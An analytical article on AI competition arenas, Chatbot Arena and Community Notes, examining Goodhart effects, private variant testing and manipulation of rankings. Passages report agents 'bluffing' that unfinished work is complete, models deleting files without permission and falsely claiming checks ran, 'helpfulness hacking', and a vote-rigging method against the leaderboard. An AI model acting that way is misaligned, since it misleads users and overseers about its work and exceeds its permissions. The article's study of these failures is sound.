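# Open submission arenas where independent AI agents compete for human approval

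## What an open submission arena is and what it selects

An open submission arena is a competition that outsiders may enter with their own AI agents, and in which a single evaluation mechanism based on human judgment decides which entries earn a reward. Public chatbot leaderboards work this way, as does Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, where AI accounts now write corrections alongside volunteers. The open market of AIs proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, would also work this way. The agents, and the developers who submit them, compete for the judges' approval. Arenas appeal to organizers who do not know how to build a good agent, or do not trust those who do, because the judges only need to recognize good work. But an arena selects the entry that scored highest with the judges, which may not be the best one.

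### The five parts

Every arena has an entry rule, an evaluator, a scoring rule, a reward, and some feedback to the entrants.

An arena's entry rule determines who may compete and with what. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous chatbots and asks them to vote for the better one. Its public ranking is for models that anyone can use. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model normally qualifies if its developer publishes its weights, sells programmers access to it, or runs it as a public service.

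The evaluator consists of the people who judge and the scoring rule that combines their judgments. On Community Notes, volunteers rate each proposed correction as helpful or not (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*). An organizer can change the scoring rule while keeping the same judges, so the rule needs its own description. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. This statistical method turns many votes between pairs of chatbots into one strength score per chatbot. The gap between two scores predicts how often one chatbot beats the other.

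The reward on Community Notes is display: a note that wins approval appears beneath the post it corrects, where every user can see it.

Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, then privately shares the results and conversation data with them. When it was called LMArena, the company told voters that developers learn from them which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human. Developers can use that knowledge to improve a chatbot or merely to make it more appealing to voters.

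### Why approval is scarce, and who controls the entrants

Some arenas have few prizes, such as a leaderboard with one first place, but more often human attention is scarce. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before it lists a rating. In seven months of Community Notes data ending in March 2026, Purnell found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still had the status "Needs More Ratings", which also covers notes that only one political side supported. Counting ratings on notes that were not shown, volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note shown and 908 for every human note shown. An AI agent can write another note with almost no effort, while each rating takes a volunteer's time.

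When entries arrive faster than judges can check them, judges rely on signs that are easy to read. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of this for scientific publishing. In the model, reviewers verify as many claims as they can and judge the rest by proxies such as benchmark scores or an appearance of technical depth. If claims arrive four times as fast as reviewers can check them, reviewers check a quarter. If the errors in the proxies also vary as much from paper to paper as real merit does, the model's correlation between score and merit drops from 1 to 0.8.

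An open submission arena resembles the usual way of training a chatbot on human feedback, but differs greatly in who controls the process. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer takes one pretrained model, fits a reward function to the judgments of human annotators, and trains the model to maximize that reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The reward function always contains some error, and the penalty is meant to limit the resulting damage. One company controls the whole process and can raise the penalty, stop early, gather better judgments or discard the run.

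In an arena, the entrants belong to different parties, and the evaluator controls none of them. Judges do not know how hard a developer has optimized an entry for their approval, and they cannot make the developer stop. An organizer can change the rules, but developers will respond to the new ones. Experiments on a single model therefore apply only partly to arenas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied how optimizing against a learned reward affects real quality. It left out deliberate manipulation of the reward because its models were too weak to attempt it, and it cautioned that its findings may not hold once models can.

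### A model of selection

Let each entry's score be

s = q + b + e.

Here q is quality, meaning what the evaluator would value in the entry after checking it fully and carefully. Persuasiveness, b, is whatever raises approval without raising quality, such as a confident tone or extra length that adds nothing. The last term, e, is noise, such as which judges happened to turn up. Each term follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, so zero stands for the average entry. Noise is independent of the other two terms, but quality and persuasiveness may be positively or negatively correlated. An arena draws N independent entries, and the entry with the highest score wins.

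Estimating how good the winner is starts with its expected score, which is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution times the standard deviation of s. The applied mathematician John D. Cook gives the integral for that maximum and notes that, by symmetry, it is half the expected range from lowest to highest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives a range of 5.015 for 100 draws, so the expected maximum is about 2.51. For ten draws it is 1.54.

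Only part of a high score is quality. An entry that scores one point above average has, on average, Cov(q,s) / Var(s) points of extra quality. Since noise is independent, Cov(q,s) equals Var(q) + Cov(q,b). Multiplying this fraction by the winning score gives

E[quality of the winner] = E[max of N standard normals] × (Var(q) + Cov(q,b)) / SD(s).

For the winner's persuasiveness, put Var(b) in place of Var(q).

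Suppose there are 100 entries, and quality, persuasiveness and noise are independent with variance 1 each. Then SD(s) is the square root of 3, and the winner is 1.45 above average in each of the three. If the standard deviation of persuasiveness doubles to 2, the winner's quality falls to 1.02 above average and its persuasiveness rises to about 4.1. The judges still do comfortably better than a random pick, but persuasion now makes up two thirds of the winning score.

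In the bad case, the standard deviation stays the same, but quality and persuasiveness have a covariance of -1.5, a correlation of -0.75. This could happen if developers had similar budgets, so that spending more on persuasiveness left less for quality. The winner's expected quality is then -0.72, lower than that of an entry picked at random.

| SD of persuasiveness | Covariance with quality | Winner's quality, N = 10 | Winner's quality, N = 100 | Winner's persuasiveness, N = 100 |
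| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 4.1 |
| 2 | -1.5 | -0.44 | -0.72 | 3.6 |

The expected maximum grows with N, and the standard deviation is always positive, so everything hangs on the sign of the remaining factor. Adding entrants raises the winner's expected quality only if Var(q) + Cov(q,b) is positive. If the sum is negative, more entrants make the winner worse. (The convex hull condition, a separate result on when competition between misaligned agents serves a user, concerns the agents' goals instead of the statistics of their scores.)

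Counting votes more accurately makes the bad case worse. Noise appears only in the denominator, so removing it completely lowers the winner's quality from -0.72 to -0.89, and the judges pick the wrong entry more reliably. The bad case can occur only if persuasiveness varies more than quality. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if quality varies more, the sum stays positive whatever the correlation.

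Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derived the same coefficient for a similar procedure that accepts everything above a high threshold instead of taking the best of N. They proved that stricter selection keeps improving the goal if the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and score. The case with covariance -1.5 does not meet this condition, because the discrepancy there (persuasiveness plus noise) has five times the variance of quality.

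It would be rash to assume that the spread of persuasiveness is narrow. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, even though they included the best performers from a selection tournament and coached elite debaters. This is only loose evidence about b, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and true information that changes a reader's mind counts as quality.

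*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) offers some reassurance about the sign of the covariance. It analyzes a game in which content creators compete for engagement and can invest in both quality and tricks such as clickbait. At equilibrium, quality and tricks are positively correlated, and data from Twitter fit that prediction. Even with this correlation, recommending content by engagement can leave users in the model worse off than recommending it at random.

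### Goodhart's law

The winner's quality falls short of its score, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, where the tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind,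 the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship. In the adversarial kind, other agents with their own goals react to the measure.

When its terms are independent, the selection model above produces only regressional Goodhart, which is mild under normal distributions. The winner is worse than its score suggests but still better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this mildness depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, and stricter selection does harm.

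Kwa and colleagues tested this in simulation. They added a random error to each true value, picked the highest sum out of N, and raised N from 1 to 65,536. The true value usually had twice the standard deviation of the error, which favored selection. With normal errors, the true value of the pick kept rising with N. With heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and then began to fall, at around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations and near 100,000 in the sixth. A large field in an arena can therefore produce a worse winner than a moderate one if judges wildly overrate a few entries, even when quality and persuasiveness are independent.

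A large field of submissions can also magnify a weak flaw in the selection method. *The random analyst* (2026) considers a researcher who searches many candidate estimates and reports the one with the best selection score. With enough candidates, the reported estimate can remain inaccurate even as the link between the score and the estimate's error approaches zero.

### How entrants change the terms

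Entries in the model are fixed draws, but real entrants respond to the arena by adapting strategically, colluding or entering adversarially. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial mechanism covers all of these, including cases where nobody intends harm.

Strategic adaptation means changing an entry in response to how the evaluator judged earlier ones, which shifts the distributions of q and b from one round to the next. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that a Llama 4 model on Arena's site was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some arenas make adaptation easy. X, for example, lets developers have a draft note evaluated before they submit it.

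Bigger rewards strengthen the incentive to game a measure. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behavior. You et al. model an author who divides a fixed amount of effort between real work and polish. A rational author does no real work if the return on polish, multiplied by the share of decisions that reviewers make without checking, is at least as large as the return on the first bit of real work. A journal or conference can pass that point while its scores still track merit well, so a good reputation doesn't rule out the problem.

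Collusion is coordination between entrants, or between entrants and judges, that wins approval the entries would not earn separately. It breaks the assumption of N independent draws. In its simplest form, one party submits several identical or nearly identical entries, called clones. Clones share their quality and persuasiveness, but if judges score each one separately, the noise in each score differs. A party with ten clones can expect its highest score to be 1.54 standard deviations of noise above what a single entry would get, with no improvement in the product. Judges who collude with an entrant add to its b.

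An adversarial entrant aims to deceive or damage the arena or its users. It deliberately pairs low quality with high persuasiveness, which lowers the covariance. One such entry among a hundred barely changes the covariance but may still win, so the covariance understates the danger. In the example with three equal variances, the best of 100 honest entries scores about 4.3. An attacker whose entry has a quality of -5, far below anything an honest developer would submit, beats that score with a persuasiveness of 9.4. Whether an attacker can be that persuasive depends on how much the judges check.

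## Chatbot Arena, where model developers compete for public votes

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

### From a prompt to a score

A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one or declares a tie. Votes cast after the names appear don't count, and each vote is followed by a new pair of chatbots. Because visitors write their own prompts, a developer can't simply train a chatbot on a fixed list of test questions. LMSYS (2024), the research group that helped run the site, gave this as its reason for adding another evaluation when many already existed.

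To score the votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one in chess. A chatbot's strength is proportional to 10^(R/400), where R is its score, so the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A chatbot with a score of 1,300 should win about 64% of its battles against one with a score of 1,200, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so it is the same for 1,100 against 1,000. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger chatbot.

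Arena can't observe the models' strengths directly, so it estimates them by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, write this as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in which a tie counts as one win for each side. The site first used Elo ratings, which adjust the two models' scores after each battle, but later switched to fitting all votes at once because that gives better estimates.

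The statistical model fits all the scores jointly, so it can predict results between chatbots that have never been paired. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, the model puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their battles. Arena needs these predictions because 190 chatbots form almost 18,000 pairs.

### A leaderboard with customers

In 2024, LMSYS said the project relied on donations of money and computing credits with no strings attached. That changed in September 2025, when LMArena began selling "AI Evaluations" to businesses, model labs and developers. The company renamed itself Arena on January 28, 2026. By June, its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*,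 2026).

Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Customers pay by use, and the research firm Sacra notes that revenue grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts a customer runs. This gives Arena a financial reason to be lenient about how many variants a developer tests, though it isn't evidence that companies can pay for a higher rank.

Arena now also ranks agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line. Voting on pairs of answers works poorly for agents because one session can take dozens of steps. Instead, Arena randomly assigns a main model to each session and records what happens. A model's "net improvement" is the average outcome of its sessions minus the average for a model picked at random. By August 13, 2026, the Arena (2026) agent leaderboard covered 49 models and about 1.79 million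 sessions.

At its launch, this leaderboard averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's corrections
- how fast the agent recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

The last two signals come from the agent's software environment, so an agent can't improve them by charming the user. The other three still depend on the user's approval, so an agent could do well on them by presenting unfinished work as complete. Arena observed agents doing this and called it "bluffing". It revised the signals in November 2026.

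In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares how well 27 models kept to what users wanted across 90,000 agent sessions. Newer generations did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have run checks.

### Private testing before a release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known criticism of the chatbot leaderboard. It audited the period from January 2024 to April 2025, using data on 2 million battles and covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers used public data, battles they scraped from the site, and prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere, an AI developer. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began investigating after Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than commercial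 rivals.

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and release whichever scored best, while the public never saw the other scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images. No academic lab had a private variant in the arena.

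The audit also notes that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead on November 21. Singh and colleagues think such quick changes are unlikely unless developers were testing several variants at once, which is a reasonable but unproven explanation.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the company's policy was secret or favored anyone. It said that the rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also said that Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including some that read images, and that this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. Singh and colleagues counted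 four from Cohere on the main arena, and said that they had submitted these to measure the effect of private testing.

Both sides are partly right about the policy. LMSYS's 2024 rules allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously, keep the results private, and withdraw the models. The rules don't mention running many variants side by side, the practice at issue here, and this omission most benefits developers who are in regular contact with the organizer. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that the practice is allowed.

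LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so nobody can advertise the best score from a private test and then release a different model. Willison found this answer disappointing because a developer can still test dozens of variants, release the top scorer and keep the other results private. He wanted each high rank to have a footnote listing the number of variants the developer had tried and their scores.

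### How much the best of many variants gains

Singh and colleagues simulated developers who test many variants and keep the best. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena correctly objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the gain depends on this spread. The expected best of ten draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The expected best of twenty is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a standard deviation of only about 27 points.

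LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. A short calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a chatbot plays 3,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. Its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near a win rate of 50%, each point of score corresponds to 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points. If a developer submits 50 identical copies (clone entries), the luckiest should score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, entirely by chance.

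New votes remove that luck, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the pool. With 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones, the 14 points fall to 7. After 30,000 votes in total, they fall to 1.4.

But the variants a developer submits differ in training, and voters may like some better than others. Suppose the true appeal of Meta's 27 variants varied with a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding the noise gives a total standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The best of 27 draws lies 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant should score 42 points above the average one. True appeal accounts for 91% of the total variance, so about 38 of the 42 points would remain however many new votes arrived.

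| Variants tested | SD of true appeal | Expected gain at 3,000 votes each | Gain that persists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 27 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| 27 | 20 | 42 | 38 |
| 27 | 40 | 81 | 79 |

LMArena's figure of 11 points is consistent with the top row. It addresses the criticism that luck inflates the scores, but it is of little use for judging what happens when developers choose between variants that really differ.

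There is little public evidence on how much variants differ. Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer with many entries can exploit such noise. The researchers then submitted two different variants of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

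If the intervals around those last two scores are 95% intervals, the gap of 38 points is a little over twice its standard error. Subtracting the noise suggests a standard deviation of about 24 points between variants. One pair is too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers had picked two variants with different strengths, but 20 points still looks like a fair assumption. Adjacent places on that stretch of the leaderboard were about four points apart, so a lasting gain of 38 points would move a model up nine or ten places, even though it raises the win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 55%.

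LMArena argued that any sizable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. In the selection model of the previous section, that is true only if the variants differ mainly in quality. Variants of one model at the end of its development share most of their knowledge and skill. They may still be better at different tasks, as Singh and colleagues note, and picking the winner would then reward some real quality. But tone, length and eagerness to please are easy to vary at this stage. If the 27 variants differed only in those, all 38 points would come from persuasiveness, and the gain would last only until voters' tastes changed.

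### Who receives the votes and prompts

Developers also compete for data, because every battle shows them what real people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its official statistics and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's total for open-weight and open-source models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The smaller percentage covers only open-source models. The finding that two companies received about as much data as 124 open models still stands.

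Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of battles, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Private variants also add to the imbalance: Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. A developer that hosts its own model also sees every prompt the model receives, whereas one whose model runs elsewhere had to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

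Although visitors can ask anything, old prompts help to predict new ones. Among 197,217 conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025, on average 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the setup was otherwise the same. Each copy then answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a test set that Arena had built from visitors' harder questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% for the copy trained without Arena data, 42.7% for the 30% copy and 49.9% for the 70% copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the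 copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

Singh and colleagues described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. The objection is sound with regard to the size of the gain. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

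Arena has since provided better evidence that training on its data improves results on its own leaderboards. In October 2026 its researchers trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes and explicit scoring criteria, and it rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. People vote on that leaderboard, so the objection about AI judges doesn't apply. The experiment covered only images, however, and the scoring criteria may account for some of the gain.

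Neither experiment establishes that the gains are superficial. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the arena instead of becoming better in general. But a multiple-choice exam like MMLU mostly measures knowledge that a model picked up much earlier in its training, so a chatbot could become much better at answering real people's questions without its MMLU score changing.

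### Models that leave the arena

Singh and colleagues' last complaint in the audit was about retired models. Arena's code listed 47, but they found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% or 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

Retirement matters because the Bradley-Terry model infers the results of battles that never took place. If A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A would beat C, which works only if all the battles test roughly the same thing. But visitors' prompts have changed a great deal. The share in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that retired early keeps a score based on a different mix of prompts.

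Singh and colleagues showed the effect in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. One model, B, beat another, D, 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first kind, and the next 1,000 increasingly from the second. When D dropped out halfway, the final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. The researchers chose win rates that differ sharply between tasks, so the simulation proves that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how badly it distorts Arena's real rankings. LMArena didn't dispute this part and promised to mark retired models clearly.

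### What the votes reward

Llama 4 is the clearest example of an entry built for the voters. The version Meta entered in the spring of 2025 scored highly, but it had been customized for human preference and was not the model people could download. After this came out, Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, according to the statement that Willison reproduced. Arena also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers.

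Meta studied what voters liked and built a separate version of its model to supply it, which is a strong form of strategic adaptation. If Meta had released that version to the public, it would have broken no rule on matching models, and the version's appeal to voters would have counted as merit on the leaderboard.

Voters have some tastes that are easy to measure. Willison observed that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better. Arena now corrects for length and formatting, a step that Min and colleagues count among its protections against gaming. The usual way to make such a correction is to add these features to the regression:

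log-odds that i beats j = (ln 10 / 400) × (R_i − R_j) + c × (x_i − x_j)

Here x could be the length of an answer, and the votes determine c. Suppose that between equally strong chatbots, an answer 200 words longer wins 55% of the time. The extra length is then worth 35 points. If a chatbot always writes 200 words more than its rival and wins 64% of the battles, it appears 100 points stronger, but the correction reduces its lead to 65 points.

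This correction removes one easy way to win, but it covers only the features that somebody has thought to measure. Flattery, a confident tone and a friendly manner still affect the score unless Arena finds a way to measure them too. The correction can also remove credit for quality, because some longer answers are more complete and the regression can't separate useful length from padding.

A model's rank by public votes can differ widely from its rank by use. When Willison wrote in 2025, his preferred model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 20th on Chatbot Arena. It was first on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to many models, when ranked by the amount of text processed that month. People who build a product on a model have more time to discover its faults than people who vote after one answer. But OpenRouter's customers also care about price and mostly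 use models for different tasks, and one large customer can shift the whole ranking. The gap between the two rankings is consistent with voters rewarding something other than usefulness, but does not prove it.

In July 2026 Arena launched a version of its leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference. Voters can't be expected to catch every factual error, since people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

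AI judges could check more answers than volunteers can, and Arena has begun to publish automatic scores for new models while it waits for human votes. But Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A developer whose model resembled the judge could therefore get a higher score without improving anything a person would notice.

### Votes from people who want a particular winner

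Min and colleagues studied what happens when some Arena voters are dishonest. Arena hides the models' names, but software can often guess from the style of an answer which model wrote it. Somebody who wants to promote a model can then vote for it whenever they recognize it. If the developer arranges this, it is collusion in the previous section's terms.

Voting for a favored model only when it appears is inefficient. With more than 190 models on the site, each model appeared in only about 1% of battles, and earlier research had found that moving up one place could take over 10,000 votes. Min and colleagues found a much more efficient method. The Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote between any two models slightly changes the position of every other model. An attacker can therefore use every battle, including those without the favored model.

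They tested this on a stored copy of about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, to avoid disturbing the live leaderboard. A few hundred well-chosen votes were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration with more of these votes, a small Microsoft model climbed 15 places, but it gained only one place from about 27,000 ordinary votes. Scores on the leaderboard are close together, which helps the attacker because a tiny change can move a model past several rivals.

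Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name, looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and can limit the number of daily votes from one internet address. Such a limit works well against an attack that needs 10,000 votes but much less well against one that needs hundreds. Min and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in September 2024. They also tested several defenses in their simulation and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones, though their experiment couldn't include Arena's live monitoring, which might catch some attackers. Community Notes has a related problem with coordinated rating, although its scoring rule makes a one-sided campaign harder.

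### The rules since 2025

Arena has changed many of its rules since the dispute. The table compares its 2024 policy with the one in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Subject | 2024 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of private variants | Not mentioned | Several allowed, as far as Arena's capacity permits |
| Score of a model after private testing | Votes from the test counted toward its listing | Preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release |
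| Match between tested and released model | Not mentioned | For early releases, the developer confirms in writing that they are identical, and Arena removes a model that differs |
| Private variants in battles | No limit stated | Every battle includes a public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only |
| Retired models | Incomplete list in the site's code | Public list |
| Scores of variants that the developer drops | Private | Private |

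The rule on fresh votes is stricter than the one LMArena first promised, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. It corrects for the 14 points due to luck but not the 38 points due to lasting appeal. The rule on identical models prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, unless the developer releases the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

Arena has also removed a smaller opportunity for developers to adapt their models to the site. In April 2026, its rules still let developers choose the system prompt for their models' tests there. A system prompt contains standing instructions that can determine a chatbot's tone and format. The October version of the rules no longer includes that permission. On the uneven display of models, Arena now describes the chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with some adjustments, and reweights the votes so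 that frequent appearances don't bias the scores. Reweighting can't replace the battles a retired model missed, and it doesn't reduce the number of extra prompts that come from frequent appearances.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and the two most relevant to private testing remain unresolved. They wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant, including those a developer withdraws, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for instance to three. Arena defends private testing on the grounds that it lets visitors try new models early and influence them before release. Publishing all the scores afterwards would not interfere with that, but a cap might. A cap could also reduce Arena's revenue if paying customers had to test less.

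## Community Notes, where AI writers compete for raters' approval

X started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot program in which volunteers wrote and rated the notes. On September 2, 2025, it admitted the first outside AI writer through a public interface, the AI Note Writer API. AI writers can propose notes but can't rate them. Raters see a label on every AI note, and the same algorithm scores AI and human notes.

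*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) supports this arrangement, arguing that AI can write notes faster and on far more posts than volunteers can, and that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. Three of the nine authors worked for X, but the paper acknowledges the risks. An AI optimized for high ratings might write persuasive notes that are wrong, which the paper calls "helpfulness hacking". Too many notes could also overwhelm the raters, and human writers might lose interest.

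Small developers were among the first to enter. One of them, Nathan Young, reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that his team's notes had received over 700,000 views in three weeks. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all notes visible on X, according to the news site Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes winning approval each day was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer arrived.

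### Approval from both sides

X chooses which notes to show with a bridging algorithm, which gives a note credit only for support that the raters' political leanings can't explain. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear.

Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula that predicts the rating rater u gives note n:

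r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's generosity. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's slant, f_n, are each a single number, and their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. A note normally needs a score above 0.40 to appear on X.

The technique is called matrix factorization. The ratings form a table with a row for every rater, a column for every note, and mostly empty cells. The computer finds the values of all the terms that best reproduce the filled cells, with a penalty on large values. It estimates the raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone, without anyone labeling raters as left or right, though in practice the viewpoints follow political ideology closely.

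*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty's weight as 0.15 on the helpfulness score and 0.03 on the slant. Because slant is penalized less, the fit uses it to explain support that comes from one side.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose left-leaning raters sit at −0.5 and right-leaning raters at +0.5, and that μ and i_u are both 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use. Holding those values fixed and solving for the other two gives:

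| Ratings on the note | Share helpful | Slant f_n | Score i_n | Above 0.40? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 right-leaning raters, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 90 right-leaning "helpful", 10 left-leaning "not helpful" | 90% | 0.85 | 0.19 | No |
| 100 raters from each side, 85 on each side "helpful" | 85% | 0 | 0.44 | Yes |

The note in the second row fails even though 90% of its raters support it. Its slant explains almost all of its ratings. Even with a helpfulness score of only 0.19 for the note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.96 from the right and 0.11 from the left, close to the actual 1 and 0. The real system estimates the raters' viewpoints at the same time and adds further rules, including one that requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

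In the selection model's terms, the bridging algorithm removes one kind of persuasiveness, a note's appeal to people who already agree with it, but can't remove the kinds that work on everyone. A neutral tone and an impressive list of links raise i_n whether or not the note is true.

### Admission, quotas and feeds

To enter an AI writer, a developer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The new writer first submits notes that raters don't see, and X checks the latest 50:

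- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that detects harassment and abuse.
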